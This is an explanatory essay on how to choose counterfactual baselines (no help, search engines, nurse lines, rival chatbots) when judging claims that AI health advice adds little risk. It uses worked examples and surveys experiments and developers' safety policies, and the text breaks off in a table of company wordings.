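# Counterfactual baselines for claims that AI advice adds little risk

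## What a counterfactual baseline is and why claims of low added risk need one

A counterfactual baseline is the situation without a given AI system, which an analyst compares to the situation with it to see what difference the system makes. The baseline matters most when harm comes through advice, where a person reads the system's answer and then either acts on it or does nothing, a choice called the downstream decision.

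Suppose a woman wakes at 2 a.m. with a tight chest and describes it to a chatbot, which says she has probably strained a muscle and can see a doctor in the morning. She goes back to bed, but she is having a heart attack, and the hours of delay worsen the damage.

Whether the chatbot caused the delay depends on what she would have done without it. She might have typed the same words into a search engine, found a page telling people with a tight chest to call an ambulance, and called one. In that case, the chatbot caused the delay. But she might also have woken her husband, who would have told her it was a muscle, or taken an antacid and gone back to sleep. The chatbot's answer would be just as wrong in those cases, but it wouldn't have caused the delay, because she would have waited anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a test from law for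 this, which is whether the harm would have occurred but for the model.

A developer who says that a chatbot "adds little risk" is claiming that, across many people, roughly as many would have come to harm without it. The quality of the chatbot's answers is relevant but cannot establish this, because added risk is the difference between the harm that occurs with the chatbot and the harm that would have occurred without it. Estimating the latter requires some account of what those people would otherwise have done.

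### Two decisions, only one of them observed

Statisticians handle the problem with potential outcomes. Each person u has two of them: Y_AI(u), the decision u makes with access to the chatbot, and Y_b(u), the decision the same person would make under baseline b. Write 1 for waiting and 0 for going to hospital. The chatbot's effect on u is then

Y_AI(u) − Y_b(u),

which is 1 if the chatbot keeps her at home when she would have gone, −1 if it sends her in when she would have stayed, and 0 if she does the same either way. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insisted that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause". So the chatbot has no effect on her as such. It has one effect relative to a search engine, perhaps a different one relative to her husband, and a third relative to no help at all. The specific alternative in such a comparison is the comparator.

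Only one of the two decisions takes place. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The woman asked the chatbot, so we can observe Y_AI but not Y_b. An interviewer can ask her what she would have done otherwise, but her answer is a guess about Y_b.

Randomization gets around the problem by estimating an average effect instead of each person's effect. Researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or the comparator, then subtract the comparator group's average decision from the chatbot group's. This difference estimates E(Y_AI) − E(Y_b) because random assignment does not depend on who was already inclined to wait. Comparing users with non-users without randomization can mislead, because people who consult a chatbot at two in the morning may be the ones who dislike going to hospital. Holland shows that when the effect is the same for everyone, the raw difference between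 the groups equals the true effect plus the difference they would have shown had nobody used the chatbot.

Random assignment cannot identify the people whose decisions the chatbot changed. In a hypothetical, very large trial of people whose chest pain needs hospital care, 33% of those using a chatbot stay home, compared with 32% of those using a search engine. The chatbot therefore keeps a net ten more people per thousand at home. It may have kept ten at home and sent nobody in, or it may have kept home eighty who would have gone and sent in seventy who would have stayed. The trial's results would be the same either way, and they are consistent with the chatbot harming anywhere from 10 to 330 people per thousand by keeping them home.

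The net figure is the right one for a claim about total harm, at least if the people on each side of the exchange had about as much to lose. It is little help in judging the case of the woman with the heart attack. Holland writes that where one particular unit is of interest, the average may be "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". Researchers can look for variation by estimating the average separately in subgroups. If the averages differ, the effect is not constant. A constant effect becomes more plausible if they agree, but every subgroup could still contain opposing effects like the eighty and the seventy.

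### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Risk, in the sense Koessler and colleagues use, combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Let R(AI) be the risk with the system in use and R(b) the risk under baseline b. Then

marginal risk = R(AI) − R(b),

and absolute risk is R(AI) with nothing subtracted. A system in a given use has one absolute risk and as many marginal risks as there are baselines to subtract. A marginal risk can be negative, when the system leaves people better off than the alternative would have. It can also be close to zero while the absolute risk is large, which happens whenever the alternative is bad too.

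Several baselines could serve as b. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list human performance on the task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The last appears in several companies' safety policies. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. They also consider it easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on their probability. That reason is weaker for everyday health advice, where harmful delays are presumably common enough for researchers to count.

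Marginal risk should be measured as an amount of added harm, not as a percentage of the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice as an example of a risk that probably grows with the number of people exposed. At 50 million consultations a month, one extra harmful delay per 100,000 consultations would add up to 500 a month.

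Some analysts estimate R(b) before R(AI). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which modellers first quantify every step of a harmful scenario as it would run without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. The procedure fits poorly where an AI system escapes human control, since that scenario has no version without AI. Bad advice is an easier case in this respect. People talked each other out of going to hospital long before chatbots, so a baseline exists, though someone has to measure it.

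### Where the reasoning came from

In AI policy, the marginal-risk argument became prominent through a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Some researchers had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, answered that the same information was already on the internet, so the finding did not show that the models made an attack more likely. They proposed that an analyst should:

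1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. establish the risk that exists without open models;
3. establish the defences that exist without them;
4. give evidence of the marginal risk;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study may still be correct. Their framework did not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models could be tuned to depict a specific person, and people with no Photoshop skills could then make such images.

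Kapoor and colleagues wrote about intentional misuse, and their argument is somewhat weaker when applied to advice. An attacker will keep looking if one source refuses, so it is fair to presume that they would have found the information anyway. The woman with the tight chest was not looking for a wrong answer, so she might not have found one elsewhere if the chatbot had not given her one. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen risks.

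Transport engineers have used baselines for longer. Williams and colleagues explain that European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. French law has a similar principle, GAME ("at least equivalent overall"). A decree of March 2017 requires every new tram, metro or similar system to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as what already exists or comparable systems elsewhere.

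The state technical service for guided transport, STRMTG, sets conditions on the comparison in its guide to applying the rule, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. It must also be the same type of system, so a metro must be compared with another metro. The builder must take account of any standards that have tightened since the reference system opened. Better protection for individual pedestrians cannot make up for weaker protection against derailments or fires. A system also cannot be approved to operate just because it is equivalent to an unsafe one.

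STRMTG does not let the operator of a new tram line count the road accidents avoided when travellers switch from cars, on the ground that this would reduce the safety of future systems. GAME is therefore a standard rather than a forecast of passengers' behaviour, and the tram must meet it however they would otherwise have travelled. A claim that AI advice adds little risk usually depends on the kind of credit that the French rule excludes, since it counts in the system's favour the harm that users avoid by no longer relying on search engines, friends or guesswork. That may be a good way to estimate a change in harm, but GAMAB does not justify it.

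### Where a baseline enters a safety case

Engineers set out claims of this sort in a safety case. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case is meant to cover a system from the start of development to decommissioning, so it has to be revised when circumstances such as the baseline change.

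Not every safety case needs a counterfactual baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes arguments that the remaining absolute risk is below a tolerable level from comparative arguments that a system is no worse than a comparator on defined dimensions. Its example of a comparative argument is that a system's misclassification rate is no higher than that of humans, at 95% confidence. Claims of low marginal risk are comparative, so they need a baseline.

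For the chatbot, the corresponding claim might be that people with chest pain wait no more often after using it than after using a search engine. A trial can support this claim. To show that the chatbot adds little risk, the safety case must also establish that these people would otherwise have used a search engine. Calling the chatbot acceptably safe further requires evidence that the search engine's record is good enough, which is the French point about unsafe reference systems.

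### Control conditions, baselines and uplift

Evidence for such claims usually comes from uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, relative to a comparator. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies the interviews covered, 15 were randomized trials that compared people with access to a language model against a control group. Control groups varied widely across the field. Some studies allowed them only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software.

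Paskov and colleagues distinguish two terms that other writers tend to treat as the same. A control condition is the comparison group inside one study. A baseline is the reference point that readers use to interpret the result or compare it with other results. Suppose a trial gives its control group a search engine without AI features and finds that chatbot users wait one percentage point more often. That difference is relative to the trial's control group, so a regulator whose baseline is a world where most people already have some other chatbot cannot treat it as the marginal risk. Neither can a regulator whose baseline is people who would have sought no help at all. One of the interviewees made a similar point about studies of AI coding assistants, noting that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so any gain is relative to what they had before.

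Uplift also has different implications in studies of misuse and studies of advice. In a study of biological weapons, better performance by participants means greater danger, so a finding of no uplift is reassuring. In a study of health advice, better performance means better decisions, and the harm to look for is a decline in performance. Finding no uplift there means that the chatbot failed to help, and a result too imprecise to show a benefit may also be too imprecise to rule out harm.

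### Why advice is harder to assess than a machine fault

Holland observes that the fundamental problem causes little difficulty with some objects. We can learn what a light switch does by flicking it, because the lamp responds the same way whenever we test it and earlier tests don't affect later ones. These assumptions often hold for physical devices, so an engineer can run the same brake with and without a new part and compare the results. They fail for the woman with the tight chest, because the chatbot's answer and her first decision would affect a second decision made with a search engine.

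She also stands between the output and the harm. For advice, the risk is a sum over every answer a that the source might give and every decision d that might follow:

R = Σ P(a) × P(d | a) × H(d),

where H(d) is the expected harm from the decision. When a brake fails, the failure acts on the car directly. Advice has to pass through the middle term, P(d | a), and there a person may ignore the answer, misread it, act on half of it or follow it to the letter. Tests that only grade answers measure the first term and leave the middle one blank.

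The middle term can also change. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that results depend on how people phrase their questions and interpret the replies. One expected little uplift for a complete novice, but possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of practice. The risk from an unchanged model can therefore shift as its users learn to use or trust it.

A source that gives dangerous answers less often can still lead to more dangerous decisions if people trust it more. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers in 4% of consultations and its users follow them 80% of the time, while a web forum gives dangerous answers in 10% of consultations and its readers follow them 20% of the time. Following these answers leads to 3.2 dangerous decisions per hundred consultations for the chatbot and 2 for the forum.

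## Choosing between no assistance, search engines and human advisers

An AI system can reduce harm relative to one comparator and increase it relative to another. In an invented example, people consult a health chatbot about symptoms, and 12 of every 1,000 consultations end in harm. If the same people had decided with no help, 20 would have come to harm, compared with 14 if they had used a search engine and 6 if they had called a nurse line.

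| Comparator | Harm per 1,000 with the comparator | Harm per 1,000 with the AI | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Search engine | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| Nurse line | 6 | 12 | +6 |

A developer who quotes the first row of the table and a critic who quotes the last can agree on every number in it but disagree about what users would have done without the chatbot, a factual question that is hard to answer.

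### No assistance

A comparison with no assistance measures the whole effect of the advice on people who would otherwise have relied on what they already knew. It suits people who had no other source of advice or would not have sought any. In a US survey in late 2025, 14% of recent users of AI health information turned to it because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they could not access a provider (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). Most of these people presumably still had access to a search engine.

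Comparing the AI with no assistance usually overstates its benefit for people who had other help. In the invented example, the chatbot prevents eight harmful outcomes per thousand relative to no help, but a search engine would have prevented six. The comparison can also overstate the AI's harm, because any source of advice misleads some people who would have been right on their own, and the AI is held responsible even for mistakes that a web page would also have caused.

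The difference between having no assistance and using a search engine depends on what people already know. *Consulting Dr. Google* (Siebenhaar and Alpers, 2026) reports two experiments on this, neither involving AI. In the first, 243 adults with no training in psychology or medicine read about a close friend with depression, social phobia or grief, then answered seven questions about diagnosis and treatment. Siebenhaar and Alpers randomly assigned about half to search the internet and the rest to rely on their own knowledge. In the second, 252 people imagined having the symptoms themselves, and anorexia replaced grief.

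Searching raised the share of correct answers about social phobia, which few people recognize, from 58% to 76% in the first experiment and from 61% to 84% in the second. For depression, all the groups scored between 80% and 83%, with or without the internet. Searchers did slightly worse on grief and anorexia, but chance could explain those differences. So a developer whose chatbot mostly answers questions about depression might get similar results whether it compares the chatbot with search or with no assistance, while one whose users ask about unfamiliar conditions would not. However, Siebenhaar and Alpers measured answers, and their participants felt no better prepared to make a decision after searching, even when they had learned something.

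Participants took part online, so those told to rely on their own knowledge could have searched anyway. Siebenhaar and Alpers think this is unlikely. Any such searching would make unaided people look more capable than they are and make an AI look worse by comparison.

Comparing an AI's own answers with the decisions of unaided people also cannot establish whether the AI reduces harm relative to no help. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of whether and where a person with given symptoms should seek care. Laypeople chose correctly in 47% to 62% of cases and language models in 58% to 76%. These figures do not measure what people decide after talking to a model. Measuring that requires a randomized study, such as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

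### Search engines

A search engine gives people access to much of the same information as a chatbot. Comparing the two therefore excludes the benefit of looking something up at all and isolates what the AI adds by combining sources into one answer and holding a conversation. This comparison fits people who would otherwise have used a search engine.

Search engines and chatbots lead to different reading habits. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed the desktop browsing of US households between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 31.1% of Google queries but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a session can contain several questions and many sessions need no web page. Still, people who search are more likely to see who published a claim.

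Experiments on learning have mostly found similar average results for chatbots and search engines. For *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative US survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned. They did not differ substantively from Google users on either measure, though they better understood the material they had researched. The same experiments could therefore show a clear benefit from ChatGPT or almost none, depending on the control group.

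In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK participants to rate true and false statements on four political topics, research two of the topics, and then rate all the statements again. The two topics each participant did not research served as the no-help baseline. Some participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model for their research, and the others used a search engine. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and the effects were nearly the same size with AI as with search.

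The "nearly the same" result is somewhat imprecise. On the study's scale, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. A difference of −0.09 would be about a third the size of the effect of doing research, and a difference of 0.13 would be half.

Luettgau and colleagues tested models from 2024. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, gpt-5-mini. They assigned 194 people to research a debated question, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with a chatbot or a search engine. They expected the chatbot users to come up with fewer new arguments and to reason less critically, but found no significant difference on either measure.

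That expectation came from Melumad and Yun's much larger studies, with 10,462 participants in all, in which people who learned from language models gained shallower knowledge. In one experiment, which PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes, they gave both groups the same facts. In another, everyone used Google, but only some saw its AI summaries. In both cases, people who read a ready-made synthesis learned less deeply. With 194 participants, Yu and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, so the two results are compatible.

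Researchers' choice of outcome also matters. In *The News with ChatGPT*, an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, those who got news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at spotting misinformation than those who used Google News. The second finding probably matters more to an analyst interested in harm.

Averages also don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. In the spring of 2023, one group used a tool built on GPT-3.5 and the other used a search engine built on Bing. The researchers did not let the AI tool hold a conversation, so the experiment isolates the effect of synthesizing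 information.

Each person made five choices. The first four were easy for GPT-3.5, but the fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space it tended to get wrong.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the choice where the model tended to err | 47% | 93% |

On the last choice, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool got a wrong answer from it and chose the wrong car, and none of them asked again to check. They also had little idea that anything was wrong, since both groups rated their tool about equally reliable.

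Whether the AI tool was better or worse than search therefore depends on how often such errors occur. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers picked the fifth choice for its difficulty. The tool's users were 3 percentage points ahead on the easy choices, which could be chance, and 46 points behind on the hard one. If both gaps are real, the tool leads to better decisions overall only when such errors affect fewer than about 6% of choices. Current models are much less likely than GPT-3.5 to get a car's dimensions wrong, so the 47% is a poor estimate for a 2026 product, though people's failure to check may have changed less.

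In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured numbers red when the model had assigned them a low probability. Accuracy on the hard choice was 26% without colouring and 53% or 58% with it, depending on whether the tool also coloured high-probability numbers green. So a comparison between an AI tool and search applies to the particular product tested, including how it displays its answers.

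Comparing an AI with search can make the AI look safer than it is if the study contains only questions that the model answers well, as it would have if it had included only the four easy choices. The comparison also hides absolute risk wherever search results are bad. It can make an AI look more dangerous than it is if the searchers are unusually careful. Spatharioti and colleagues recruited experienced online workers with approval rates of at least 99% and required at least one search before each choice, whereas someone searching late at night might stop at the first result.

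### Human advisers

Comparing an AI with a nurse, lawyer or other professional tests the effect of replacing someone who can ask about things the client has not mentioned, refuse to advise without an examination, or refer the client elsewhere. Some of these abilities are separate from the quality of the advice. For example, nurses on the Australian helpline in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* can transfer a caller to an ambulance service or to an after-hours helpline staffed by family doctors. A chatbot that gives the same recommendation may leave the person to make the call.

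Thierrin, Augsburger and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a telephone triage service for non-critical emergencies in Switzerland*, studied a phone line whose nurses have at least five years' experience and can consult a doctor on duty. They asked 412 callers what they would have done without it, and 242 said they would have gone to an emergency department or walk-in clinic. The nurses suggested something else to 114 of those callers, and 100 complied. But the nurses told 42 of the other 170 callers to go to an emergency department. A chatbot that merely reassured people might reduce emergency visits as much as the nurses did, while failing to refer the callers they sent to an emergency department.

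Fewer visits do not necessarily mean less harm, either. *Medication-related calls received by a national telenursing triage and advice service* covers 1,277 Australian calls in which people had meant to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department. The nurses advised none of them to do so. That saved money, but estimating R(nurse) would require data on what happened to the callers afterwards.

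A professional adviser is a suitable comparator for people who had access to one and would have used it. For others, this comparison overstates the AI's risk, because it measures the AI against help they would never have had. The opposite mistake is to compare the AI with whichever human is convenient and treat the result as evidence about professionals.

A comparison between AI and human advice depends on who the human adviser is. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. The AI affirmed what they intended to do in 87% of conversations,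 compared with 47% for the humans. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 with no advice.

If these differences were real, the AI would have cost the charity £4.6 per person compared with no advice and £2.5 compared with a human adviser. But the human advisers were members of the public with no special training, so the smaller figure would not show that the AI is a good replacement for a financial adviser. Chat studies also face a newer problem, which is that participants may doubt what they are told. Maier and colleagues promised no deception, but only 64% of the people talking to a human believed it. Their main results held when they excluded the doubters.

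### Weighting the comparators by what users would have done

Few systems have users who would all have turned to the same place. The alternative mix describes this variety by giving each alternative k a share s_k, the proportion of users who would have chosen it. The shares add up to 1. The baseline is then the average of the alternatives' risks, weighted by their shares:

marginal risk = R(AI) − Σ_k s_k × R(k).

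Suppose that 30% of the health chatbot's users would have had no help, 50% would have used a search engine and 20% would have called the nurse line. The baseline is

0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 14.2

harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations. The chatbot's rate is 12, so its marginal risk is −2.2. On average it makes its users safer.

The chatbot reduces harm in two of the groups and increases it in the third. Among the 300 people per thousand who would have had no help, the expected number of harmful outcomes falls from 6 to 3.6. Among the 500 who would have used a search engine, it falls from 7 to 6. Among the 200 who would have called the nurse, it doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, which is the increase of 6 per thousand nurse-line callers shown in the table. A developer who publishes only the overall change of −2.2 leaves out the harm to this last group, which the product could most easily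 help by sending people with certain symptoms to the nurse line.

Whether the chatbot adds or reduces harm overall depends on what its users would otherwise have done. If the other two options stay in the proportion of three to five, the chatbot starts to add harm once about 41% of its users would otherwise have called the nurse line. The same chatbot could therefore lower risk in a country with no nurse line and raise it in one where everyone knows the nurse line's number.

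These subgroup figures assume that the chatbot's harm rate is 12 per thousand in every group, which may well be false, because people who would have called a nurse may have worse symptoms. The rate could be 10 among those who would have had no help, 12 among the searchers and 15 among the nurse callers. The average would still be 12 and the total still −2.2, but the chatbot would be worse by 9 per thousand for the nurse callers instead of 6. So only the subgroup figures depend on the assumption, provided that the 12 is an average over the actual users.

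The rates for the alternatives need similar care. R(search) should be the risk of searching among people who would have searched. A trial that randomly assigns all kinds of people to a search engine doesn't measure this risk, because it includes people who are bad at searching and would have asked a friend.

### Estimating the shares

Surveys are the obvious way to estimate the shares, but most published ones measure something else. A poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported by Medical Economics (2026), found that 80% of US adults had obtained health information from professionals, 68% from search engines, 32% from AI and 29% from social media. These percentages cannot serve as shares because people use several sources, which brings the total to 209%. YouGov asked Americans where they turn first, and 24% named a search engine and 8% an AI tool. Counting only one source per person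 is an improvement, but the results describe the general public, not the people who chose an AI.

It is better to ask directly about the alternative, as West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* does with a question on whether AI advice had led people not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". In the survey that Raynes and Maese report, 14% of recent users said yes. That is a share of people over a month, but the formula uses a share of consultations. The question also leaves out people whom the AI persuaded to see a doctor. And 59% of recent users said they used AI for research before a visit, so for them the AI may have added to the doctor's advice instead of replacing it.

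Callers may also misremember what they had intended to do. Thierrin and colleagues interviewed callers by telephone two to four weeks after the call, when the nurse's advice and the course of the illness could already have affected their memory. Only 446 of the 2,034 selected calls led to an interview. The researchers also excluded callers who had died in the meantime. They had good ethical and practical reasons for this, but an estimate of harm that excluded these callers would omit the worst outcomes.

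The Australian helpline asks callers what they had originally intended to do. It asks this during the call, before the nurse gives a final recommendation. A chatbot could ask a random sample of users the same question before its first answer. Many would be unable to say, since in about 29% of the Australian medication calls, people had not known what to do before they rang.

Shares also vary between groups and with the time of day, so a single national mix would be wrong for nearly all of the people described here. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. According to PBS, about four in ten people who used AI for health information wanted help outside business hours, when a family doctor is not available.

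Usage logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 households and compared those that adopted ChatGPT earlier with those that adopted it later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell, and 20 to 30 weeks later they were down by about 39% of their earlier average. But households choose when to adopt, and whatever led them to it, such as a new job or course, may have changed their searching too.

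The 39% is not search's share of the mix either. To estimate that share, an analyst needs the number of searches lost for each AI consultation gained. If a household began consulting AI ten times a week and made four fewer searches, search's share would be 40%, provided that each AI consultation that replaced searching replaced exactly one search and that no consultation prompted new searches. Logs also don't record conversations with a husband or a nurse. These logs also omit what people typed to ChatGPT, so nobody can use them to separate health questions from requests for recipes.

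A staggered launch addresses self-selection because the company decides when people gain access. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Shi and colleagues compared households that had already been using ChatGPT without accounts with households that had used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but there was no detectable overall change in conventional searches. Households that had searched little beforehand made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a 36% drop, while the estimate for heavy searchers was positive and imprecise. The contrast with the 39% suggests caution about figures based on voluntary adoption, though the two designs measure different things. The launch shows only what one added feature replaced among existing users, so it cannot show what ChatGPT as a whole replaced when they first started using it.

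Outages let researchers study what people do when AI becomes unavailable without warning. To study ChatGPT's influence on investors, Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used OpenAI's incident reports to find 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. A researcher could similarly check whether calls to a nurse line rise when a chatbot fails. Self-selection is less of a concern because users do not choose when an outage happens.

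But outages are short, and people can postpone questions that are not urgent. Many also switch to another chatbot. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reports that searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 109% during an outage on June 10, 2025. People who are used to asking an AI may also no longer know the nurse line's number, so their behaviour during an outage may differ from what they would have done had the chatbot never existed.

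With methods this rough, a developer may be able to narrow a nurse line's share only to between 10% and 45%. In the invented example, with the other two alternatives still in a three-to-five ratio, the marginal risk would then lie between −3.2 and +0.4 per thousand, so the developer could not say whether the chatbot reduces or increases harm.

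## Baselines that already contain AI

The invented health chatbot replaced a nurse line, a search engine or no help. In 2026, many of its users would have asked another chatbot instead, so an analyst has to decide whether to include that other chatbot in the baseline.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

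Two correct calculations can give opposite results if they use different baselines. The invented chatbot's rate is 12 harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations. The mix it replaced had a rate of 14.2, so the chatbot prevents 2.2 relative to what people did before they began to ask AI. But if all its users would otherwise have asked a rival chatbot with a rate of 10, it adds 2, and removing this one product would prevent those 2.

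A baseline set in the past can still include AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so a baseline of 2023 technology includes chatbots that people could ask about their symptoms. A developer who wants to exclude them needs an earlier date or an explicit list of the tools people may use.

### Which AI to compare with

A developer's previous model is the natural baseline for an update, because the developer often withdraws the old version and moves its users to the new one. The comparison shows whether those users are now worse off, but not whether the old version was any good.

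A competitor's model is a suitable baseline for users who would otherwise have gone to that competitor. Chen and Alaga's phrase "most risk-enabling" fits misuse better than advice, because someone planning an attack will look for the model that helps most, while a woman with a tight chest will open whatever chatbot is on her phone. A baseline for advice should therefore weight each rival chatbot by how many users would have chosen it, and the worst one on the market may warrant hardly any weight.

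Open-weight models raise a further issue because nobody can withdraw them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets out the case for including them in baselines: an open model that only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds little risk. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept comparisons with other models but object to relying on them alone. A company can quickly withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but not an open one. They therefore consider it bad risk management to justify each open release by the small risk it adds over the last one.

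The same difference affects how long a comparison stays valid. If a developer weakens its safeguards because a competitor's closed chatbot is worse, and the competitor then fixes its chatbot, the justification no longer holds. An open model will still be available next year, although few people with chest pain would download one. They are more likely to use one through an app another company built.

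### Search engines that give AI answers

When a developer compares a chatbot with a search engine, the baseline often already includes AI. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compares Google's results for the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries. In the United States, the share of queries that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, the rise came from Google's changes and not from new search habits. Worldwide, 58% of the health queries returned an AI answer in 2025.

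How often a search returns an AI answer depends on the wording of the query and where the person is. AI answered 60% of queries phrased as questions but 12% of queries meant to find a particular website. Searches from France, Turkey and China returned no AI answers. Two research teams running the same trial in 2025, one in Paris and one in Chicago, could therefore both call the control condition "Google" but measure marginal risk against different baselines.

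Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers drew on a narrower range of information than traditional results and cited more sources of low credibility. They did not measure the decisions that followed, so AI answers may have made searching either safer or more dangerous. If AI answers lowered the search engine's rate in the invented example from 14 to 11 harmful outcomes per 1,000 searchers, a chatbot that stayed at 12 would go from preventing 2 to adding 1.

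The AI answers in Google Search run on Gemini models, so if Google compared Gemini with its search engine, it would partly be comparing Gemini with itself. The marginal risk would then not include any mistake that both made. If the baseline is meant to be pre-AI, the simplest remedy is to switch off the AI answers in the control group. If it is meant to be post-AI, researchers should leave them on and record how many participants saw one.

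### Company policies

Most of the baselines that developers have committed to are in their safety policies, which deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The policies do not set a baseline for everyday advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers severe harms such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident. Five hundred delayed trips to hospital would probably fall outside it, because each would be a separate incident. The policies are still the best evidence of how developers reason about baselines.

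OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI was still applying this policy in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. In May 2026, OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a supplement and described the older document as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The supplement keeps the 2021 date for its middle tier of biological and chemical risk. For the lowest tier, OpenAI compares a model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date, so the baseline changes as search engines do.

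The 2021 date helps determine whether OpenAI considers a model dangerous, but OpenAI can take other companies' AI into account when deciding how well to protect the model. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

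Anthropic's position has changed more. In its May 2025 policy, the company promised safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level, but allowed itself to lower them if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent measures. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. One threshold in this version concerns teams that could use a model to develop novel chemical or biological weapons for which they would "otherwise" need a world-leading specialist. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

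Williams and colleagues collected the wording of four other companies as it stood in October 2025:

| Company | What it compares a model with |
|---|---|
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" |
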